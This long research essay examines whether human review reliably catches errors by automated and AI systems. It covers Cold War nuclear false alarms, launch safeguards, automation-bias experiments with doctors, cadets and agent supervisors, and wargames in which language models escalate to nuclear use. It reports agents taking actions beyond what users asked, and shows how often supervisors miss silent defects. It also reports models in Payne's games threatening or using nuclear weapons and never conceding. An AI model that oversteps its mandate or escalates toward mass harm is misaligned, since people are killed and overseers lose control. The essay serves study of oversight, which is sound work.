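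NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip in the equipment that composed them failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos. The error entered after the computers had analysed the sensor data, so NORAD's own screens were correct, and NORAD had no display of what it was transmitting to everyone else. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again.

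The procedure continued even after people had correctly concluded that there was no threat. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a conference of senior commanders partly to make sure everybody knew this. Such a conference normally included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

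NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of its outgoing ones. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The officers could already make that comparison and needed only an instruction to do it first. Fail-safe reviews are meant to find such flaws before they cause an alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out these reviews with AI in mind.

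Official inquiries disagree about how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO wrote in 1981 that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and its officials testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views can be right if the main danger was a Soviet response to American bombers preparing for war, rather than a mistaken American launch. When journalists asked whether one side's alert could set off the other's, an unnamed defence official would not rule it out.

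The best-known story from this period may be the one about the faulty chip. The former defence secretary Robert Gates wrote in a memoir, quoted by the National Security Archive, that an aide, William Odom, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, and waited for confirmation. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

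Gates's account places the incident in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the hour fits and the figure 2,200 contains only twos and zeros, like the chip's errors, although the figure 250 does not. On either date, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and a report from other sensors changed the outcome.

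In a memo from the autumn of 1979, Odom opposed launching missiles in response to electronic warnings because the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack (National Security Archive, 2019).

### Petrov's five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the early-warning bunker south of Moscow. US-Soviet relations were very bad. NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, as Forden and colleagues recount, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks before.

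According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, largely by guessing. He knew the satellite system had flaws and thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. He told the Sun Journal that anyone launching such an attack would have to be "completely crazy". He looked for visual confirmation of the launch and found none.

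Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) also mentions that ground radars showed nothing, but he could have learned very little from this. Forden and colleagues estimate that a missile from the American mainland would appear on Russian radars tens of minutes after the satellites detected it. Sunlight probably caused the alarm, and the Soviet Union later added satellites that watched the missile fields from another angle. Reflected sunlight is much less likely to trigger both sets of satellites at once.

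The warning system had already alerted the general staff automatically when Petrov, who had no veto, phoned to say that the alarm was false. He was a well-placed officer giving his superiors a second opinion that contradicted a computer they had reason to trust. Popular accounts often get his role slightly wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), which also discusses a false report about a Chinese ship that came to light in 2026, describes a decision not to alert superiors.

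The alarm alone is also unlikely to have led to a launch. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet procedure from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. After a validated alarm, the leadership could send a "preliminary command", which made the forces physically able to receive a launch order. The general staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Because Soviet plans allowed retaliation to wait, Petrov's hunch was not the only protection against a mistaken launch. His call was still brave and correct, and nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack.

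### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a Black Brant XII rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues concluded that it was so alarming because its flight resembled that of an American Trident submarine missile. The first two stages dropped away too low for the radars to see, and the spent third stage followed the rocket at about the same distance as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage had roughly the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nose cone at about the moment a Trident would.

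The rocket was heading away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have been the start of a larger attack, with its warhead exploding at high altitude to blind the radars. If more Tridents were following from the Atlantic, Moscow might have had less than ten minutes.

President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm. Russia has never released the official details, so the rest is inference. Forden and colleagues think Russian leaders were reassured by their satellites, which had a clear view of the American missile fields and showed no launches. The satellites could not rule out an attack from submarines, which may explain why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

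By 2000 most of these satellites had failed or were drifting, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the rest could watch the missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. Someone who saw the same radar picture during a gap in coverage would have had no satellite data to compare it with. An organisation can lose an independent check by failing to maintain the equipment, even if its rules about who decides stay the same.

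### Always and never

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre describes the "always/never dilemma", the tension between always carrying out a legitimate launch order and never launching without one. Almost anything that blocks a wrongful launch can also block a legitimate one.

American forces use three main safeguards on the "never" side. Coded locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Authentication lets crews check that an order is genuine. The two-person rule requires two people to act together. Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority* lists the rule for missile crews, submarines and bombers.

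Suppose, for illustration, that one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders and one in 100 would refuse a valid order. If their faults are independent, a pair who must act together will launch wrongly once in a million times but fail to carry out a valid order about 2% of the time. American designers made up for these failures with spare crews. When any two of five crews can launch the missiles, the chance that fewer than two comply is below one in a million, and requiring a second crew makes a wrongful launch even rarer.

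Until the 1960s the Soviet Union relied on separate storage rather than locks to prevent unauthorised launches. A different organisation kept the warheads away from the missiles, so a missile crew could not have started a nuclear war alone. When the Soviet Union put armed missiles in silos, it needed another barrier, and the preliminary command became part of it. A former official told Podvig that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though no amount of testing could have confirmed that they succeeded.

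None of these devices would have helped much with the four false alarms, because a leader's order is genuine even if it is based on a false warning.

### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

If a state plans to wait for confirmation of an attack, the first explosions may kill the people who are waiting. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union addressed this problem with Perimeter, a system that used special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to missile silos, bypassing every command post in between.

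Once the leadership had sent the preliminary command, at least one reserve command post could order a launch by itself, but only after confirming that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the general staff's central command post were gone. The arrangement therefore automated parts of the transmission and perhaps some of the checking.

Accounts disagree about whether Perimeter needed a human decision to order a launch. In the most alarming version, the "Dead Hand", the system would issue the order by itself once the conditions held. The National Security Archive calls Perimeter "semi-automatic", with a few officers in a deep bunker launching the rockets. Podvig reports that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which the Soviet Union would have switched on in a crisis after warning its adversary. According to the documents he cites, the idea lacked support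 among the leadership and the system never ran that way. But he says nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. If their instructions were to launch whenever three lights came on, they would have exercised little judgment.

The system's effect on risk is also disputed. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that it put launch orders in the hands of a few people "with so much automation". But leaders who are confident of retaliation after their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This argument holds only if the system's conditions are hard to meet by accident. The system required an earlier decision by living leaders and explosions on home soil, which are far harder to mistake than a flash on a satellite image. An AI system that could launch on its own reading of satellite data would have neither protection.

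### Who checks the commander?

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) sorts nuclear safeguards into three types and asks whether armies should adopt them for AI-controlled forces. Soldiers can question, delay or refuse an order, so one corrupt or mistaken commander does not automatically control everyone below. If obedient machines replace those soldiers, a hacker, a plotter or a misaligned AI system at the top of the chain of command could control the whole force.

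Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, and codes and authentication are used to ensure this. Containment means that one compromised part cannot bring down the rest, because it reaches only a limited share of the force and shares no weakness with the other parts. NORAD's warning network lacked similar containment in 1979, when test data in one computer reached four command centres. Soundness of command means checking whether a genuine order should be carried out, either by requiring several people to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

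Commanders usually welcome integrity and containment, which keep other people from controlling their forces. Soundness limits the commanders themselves, and Torges points out that they typically have to agree to it. They can reasonably object that each extra person who must consent may be dead, unreachable or wrong when a valid order has to go out.

But they do not always resist successfully. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the Soviet general secretary could not order a launch alone. He reports a belief that the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also had to take part, but says there is no reliable information about exactly who was required. The American president can still order a launch alone. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates has called on all nuclear-armed states to involve at least two people in any decision to use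 nuclear weapons. This would extend to the top of the chain a rule that launch crews already follow. It is also the only one of Torges's three types aimed at preventing a legitimate commander from acting on false information, which was the danger in the four false alarms.

### Human judgment or a second sensor

The officials responsible for the American system credited people with catching its errors. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that another malfunction might well cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. Hart and Goldwater agreed that people had correctly evaluated what the electronics got wrong. Petrov is the best case for this view. The computer had classified the signal as an attack, no other sensor could settle the matter in time, and he had to rely mostly on his sense of how a war would begin.

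In the other three cases, people mainly checked the warning against a different instrument. Radar operators and raw satellite data showed that the 1979 attack was a simulation, direct sensor displays showed that the chip's warnings in 1980 were false, and satellite data probably reassured Moscow in 1995. Forden and colleagues argue that America's warning satellites have so far mattered most for assuring leaders that nobody has launched anything. Even a calm, sceptical officer can do little except guess with only one source of data.

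The evidence suggests that a second sensor is the more dependable protection, though somebody still has to consult it. In 1980, a simple program could have compared NORAD's messages with the direct feeds, probably faster than the duty officers did. Petrov's reasoning would have been harder to program in advance, but it was also fallible. He reasoned that the Americans would never start with only five missiles, but an attack could start with just one, a possibility the Russians had to consider in 1995.

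Scott Sagan, the political scientist who wrote *The Limits of Safety*, doubts that the good outcomes prove much. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, a false alert that coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have ended worse. He also thinks defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual than to admit that they had designed parts of the system badly. According to a GAO review, false events were still occurring in 1985.

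The numbers support his caution. Four correct judgments in four serious alarms are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 53%. Adding the 147 American conferences about possible threats would lower that limit to about 2%, but most of those were much easier cases. The four alarms are also not a fair sample, because they are famous for being frightening and ending well. If one had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. The record is also incomplete. Historians learned only decades later of another American false alert, on 28 May 1980, and its details were still secret in 2012. Podvig found almost no documents on Soviet accidents, though he is fairly confident that the most serious ones are known.

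Every alarm in the record was false, so someone who dismissed all warnings without looking at them would have been right every time. The cases therefore provide no evidence of how often people would recognise a real attack. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater noted an "air of confusion" after officers had identified the bad data, and questioned whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with similar stray data.

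## Experiments on people who supervise automated advice

The false alarms of the Cold War are too few and too varied to show how often a person supervising a machine catches its errors. Experimenters can plant errors and count how many the person fails to catch. They mostly look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

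### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants played ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

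Participants changed 23% of their answers. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew the least about AI switched about 20% of the time, people with moderate knowledge 25%, and people who knew the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. Participants also switched slightly more often in the harder rounds and when told the adviser had been extensively tested.

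These figures include switches to both right and wrong advice, so they are a limited measure of errors. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Someone who does that poorly at the task could reasonably defer to a well-tested algorithm.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. The cadets were also better at the task, but the gap remained after adjusting for skill. Kahn and her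 co-authors suspect that military training helped, though they cannot prove it.

If an AI aid gave wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 identifications, then at these rates cadets would switch from a right answer to a wrong one about 8 times, and members of the public about 18 times. More errors than that would get through, because some people make the same mistake as the AI before they see its advice. The experiment does not count these errors, since these people have no reason to switch, but the miss rate in the formula for residual risk has to include them.

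### Deciding together and creating together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect, but scored 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

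When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. When they created open-ended work, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above. The second figure comes from only 34 measurements and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that in creative work the person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

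Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. In one set of experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people advised by the AI with 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the AI again scored 73%, but people advised by the AI scored 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the AI.

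Organisations have most reason to use AI for tasks it does better than their staff, but those are the tasks where staff seem worst at telling its good advice from its bad. This is a problem for anyone relying on a human veto.

These results do not justify removing the person, because the experiments mostly measure average performance, while a reviewer of high-consequence actions is there to stop a rare disaster. An officer who rejected several correct verdicts for every false one caught would score poorly in a meta-analysis but might still prevent a war.

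Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the analysis on 420 papers about generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. The basic pattern has therefore not changed with better models.

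Results were better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the job. This comparison is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. It is consistent with the argument for giving an AI system a bounded part of a task instead of asking it for a verdict that a person then approves.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Many recent experiments on wrong advice test doctors, because medical cases can have known answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions unaided. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical sources, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

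CORA's errors still did harm. In 48 cases the physician started out right and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them. Judging from the paper's counts, both were wrong at the start in another 44 cases, and the physician never recovered. So CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the final answer was wrong in 61 of those 92. The physicians therefore missed about two thirds of CORA's errors, or 83 errors per 1,000 decisions. CORA alone would have been right about 87.5% of the time, which is better than the physicians did with its help.

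*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases. The experimenters planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

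Wrong automated advice can also mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

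Two other trials are more encouraging. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 doctors on difficult kidney cases, 53 of them with suggestions from GPT-5. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. But the 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so this result doesn't show how often doctors fail to catch a bad suggestion. The bigger problem was that when the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor ignored the correction about half the time.

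In the other trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with an AI system that was rarely wrong. The AI led them into an error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But it made only 120 errors, so it misled pathologists in a tenth of the cases where it was wrong.

Four of these experiments allow a rough comparison on the same basis:

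| Participants | How often the AI was wrong | Right answers lost per 100 AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Young members of the public, aircraft | About half the time | 18 |
| West Point cadets, aircraft | About half the time | 8 |
| Physicians, skin conditions | 12.5% | 18 |
| Pathologists, lung tissue | 2.3% | 10 |

The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the tasks have little in common. Still, every group's miss rate is far above the one in 10,000 that would make a human veto over a launch decision reassuring. The last column excludes errors that people would have made anyway.

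### People supervising agents

An AI agent acts as well as advises, so its supervisor has to notice when something has gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an agent that wrote computer code. The code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a silent defect, which the available checks did not detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some looked at evidence of the defect and misread it. The simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 was a silent defect, since nothing on the screens indicated a fault.

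In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people with no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. A second left the review to an AI model. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

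The standing rules worked worst, letting through about 60% of the unwanted actions. Even when users had to approve each action, roughly 40% went through.

This result is only weak evidence against action limits, which are also rules set in advance, because the participants set hardly any limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the standing rules. An action limit avoids depending on someone's attention only if it is set to "never".

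### Why people stop checking

Some experiments support Naito's assumption that reviewers relax when errors are rare. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

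The table above does not show this pattern. Pathologists saw an error only once in about 44 readings, yet they lost fewer right answers than members of the public did when the advice was wrong half the time. This is probably largely because the pathologists were experts and had the tissue in front of them. So reviewers who can easily check the original evidence can sometimes catch errors even when they are rare. Nobody has run the experiment with an error rate of one in 10,000, at which a supervisor might never see an error in their career.

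Skills may also fade. Another interviewee said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated all their code with AI. A slide in *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), warns that people who are out of the loop understand the situation less well and are worse at taking over. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats loss of skill as a gradual risk, so hour-long experiments cannot measure it.

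Time pressure removes the chance to check advice independently. Interviewees described accepting output without much thought when rushed. In the aircraft experiment, people deferred more in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Having time does not guarantee that people will check. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, which is longer than an American president would have to decide on a nuclear launch.

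There is also evidence, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, that people defer more to a machine when its output is difficult to verify, even though such output most needs a second opinion.

Explanations meant to help people judge AI advice can make their decisions worse. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. In a separate study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), visual explanations did not undo the harm of biased AI advice.

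However, the 2026 meta-analysis found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations. Apparent support from citations also made physicians more likely to accept CORA's advice when it was right, from 34% of the time to 77%. If the AI is usually right, explanations that make people trust it more will raise their average score, even though they also accept more of its errors.

People may not notice when an AI's advice misleads them, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review worked. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people with no assistant, yet consulting the assistant made them more confident.

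### Tests of remedies

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested Ghanem's recommendation that people commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's. The experiment involved 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who committed first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two groups with AI could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who committed first scored 8.9 points lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

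The trial did not measure whether committing to an answer first helps people resist wrong advice, which is what a safety designer wants to know. The AI was better than the doctors, and nobody planted errors in its advice. A procedure that makes people stick to their own view will look bad whenever the machine is usually right. The cadets and the dermatology physicians all committed first, and some of them still followed wrong advice.

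In the trial, doctors who committed to an answer before consulting the system then pasted that answer in along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it. Software meant to give an independent second opinion should not receive the first one.

A warning about the particular answer may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its recommendations for three of them contained planted serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three models from other companies or model families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly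 be from 1 to 14 points.

The result is promising for planted errors, but it provides little evidence about the errors ChatGPT makes on its own, which the other models may share.

The evidence that better displays help is weaker. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets did well, but the doctors in Pakistan were still misled after their 20-hour course.

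Making people more sceptical can also lead them to reject good advice. The doctors in Bentegeac and colleagues' study already ignored half of the good corrections, and further warnings could have made them ignore more. This matters less when the reviewer's only power is to stop an action that can safely wait.

### Which tasks suit a human reviewer

These experiments support choosing tasks that the reviewer could do well without the machine and that leave enough time to look at the original evidence. They also support choosing tasks whose failures are visible. A software team can make many hidden defects visible by writing better tests.

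The advantage of creative tasks probably comes from dividing the work so that the reviewer has less to check and more time to check it. Asking for a draft instead of a recommendation does not achieve that by itself. Drafting a set of strike options would count as a creative task, but the officer who reviews the draft still has to decide whether each option is sound, and a polished document can hide a mistake.

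A judgment that missiles are on the way is hard to check, and making it means choosing between fixed options, the kind of task on which people and AI did worst together. If the AI reads sensor data better than the officers do, the meta-analyses suggest that the officers will also struggle to tell when it is wrong.

### From the laboratory to a missile-warning crew

None of the participants in these experiments was on duty in a warning centre, and their mistakes had almost no consequences for them. The cadets are the closest match to warning crews, but they were students who identified aircraft alone, in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Warning crews work in teams, train for years and can phone a radar site. These advantages could make them much better at catching errors, and seem to have done so in 1979 and 1980.

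Warning officers also start with different expectations from the participants. A participant has no particular reason to think that the next aircraft is friendly, whereas a warning officer knows that every previous attack warning has been false. That should make the officer harder to fool in calm times, but in a severe crisis, when an attack seems plausible, the officer might be easier to fool than the participants.

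Kahn and her co-authors also could not test errors of omission, in which the machine gives no alert and people fail to act. For a warning crew, that would mean missing a real attack. An officer's behaviour also depends on orders. If standing procedures tell crews to trust the system more than they should, officers' own resistance to automation bias will not help much.

Trained crews in combat can trust automated systems too much or too little. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the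 crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

Realistic drills could close only part of this gap. Showing that a crew misses fewer than 1% of a machine's false verdicts would again take about 300 convincing drills, with the crew catching the false verdict in every one. The crew would have to believe each time that the attack might be real, and no responsible commander could arrange that 300 times.

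## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can test a language model in as many simulated nuclear crises as they can afford, whereas no commander can put a warning crew through 300 convincing attacks. They use these simulations, which have no human supervisor, to study what a model would do, or advise, if the choice to use nuclear weapons were its own.

### The first wargames with language models

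In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated to some degree, and the escalation was hard to predict. Most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons, and some of the justifications the models gave were about deterrence or striking first. Rivera and colleagues warn that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results.

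*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, and OpenAI's models simulated similar teams. The game had no nuclear option. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more advanced GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions, respectively.

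The models were less aggressive than the experts in some respects. They were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, for example, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI-enabled weapon do the targeting. More surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A model whose choices don't change with such descriptions is a poor substitute for a particular person's judgment.

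### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed study of nuclear choices by language models, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

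In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven involved diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres.

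At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it escalated to each level (a game against itself counts as two appearances).

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical (battlefield) nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
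| Threats to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly, though models sometimes fought less hard.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended most on the scenario. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of six appearances and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won 75% of the time. In one of these games, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes just before the deadline, right after Gemini had predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios.

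The models mostly gave practical reasons for using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Claude often cited its reputation, arguing that it could not "afford to appear weak" because rivals elsewhere would take advantage. GPT-5.2, behind on the last turn of one game, described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It also tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Gemini justified the only deliberate all-out attack by arguing that its chance to strike first was disappearing.

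These explanations are useful but may not be what caused the choices. The models had to write their assessments before choosing, so the explanations were not simply made up afterwards. But in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

### Rules that rewarded escalation

Payne wrote in a companion essay, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), that nuclear use was "near-universal", and many headlines repeated his figure of 95% of games. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or a higher option in at most 11% of its actions. Both figures can be right, because the first is per game and the second is per action. An average game involved about 31 choices of action, so a rate of 8% per choice would produce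 at least one such action in more than nine games out of ten.

The 95% figure may also be slightly too high as a measure of nuclear use. Payne counted every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, but two of the options above that level are threats. A game in which one side threatened to destroy cities without firing anything would therefore count as nuclear use.

The post's main complaint is about the simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. There were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out wars, both attributed to GPT-5.2 in the table above. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, and in these two cases it had chosen a final warning and a limited nuclear campaign.

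Payne wanted to represent miscommunication and technical failure, which is reasonable because real accidents can turn a limited action into a larger one. The results are still informative about what could happen if a model made nuclear threats in an accident-prone world, but they shouldn't count as the model's decisions.

The scoring is a more serious problem. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules gave both sides a reason to use one. Some scenarios encouraged nuclear use more directly. In the one where Gemini chose all-out war, both players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched may simply have been following instructions.

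Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found some evidence that AI players' goals affect whether they escalate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players could write their own moves and set their own aims, and they avoided war even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

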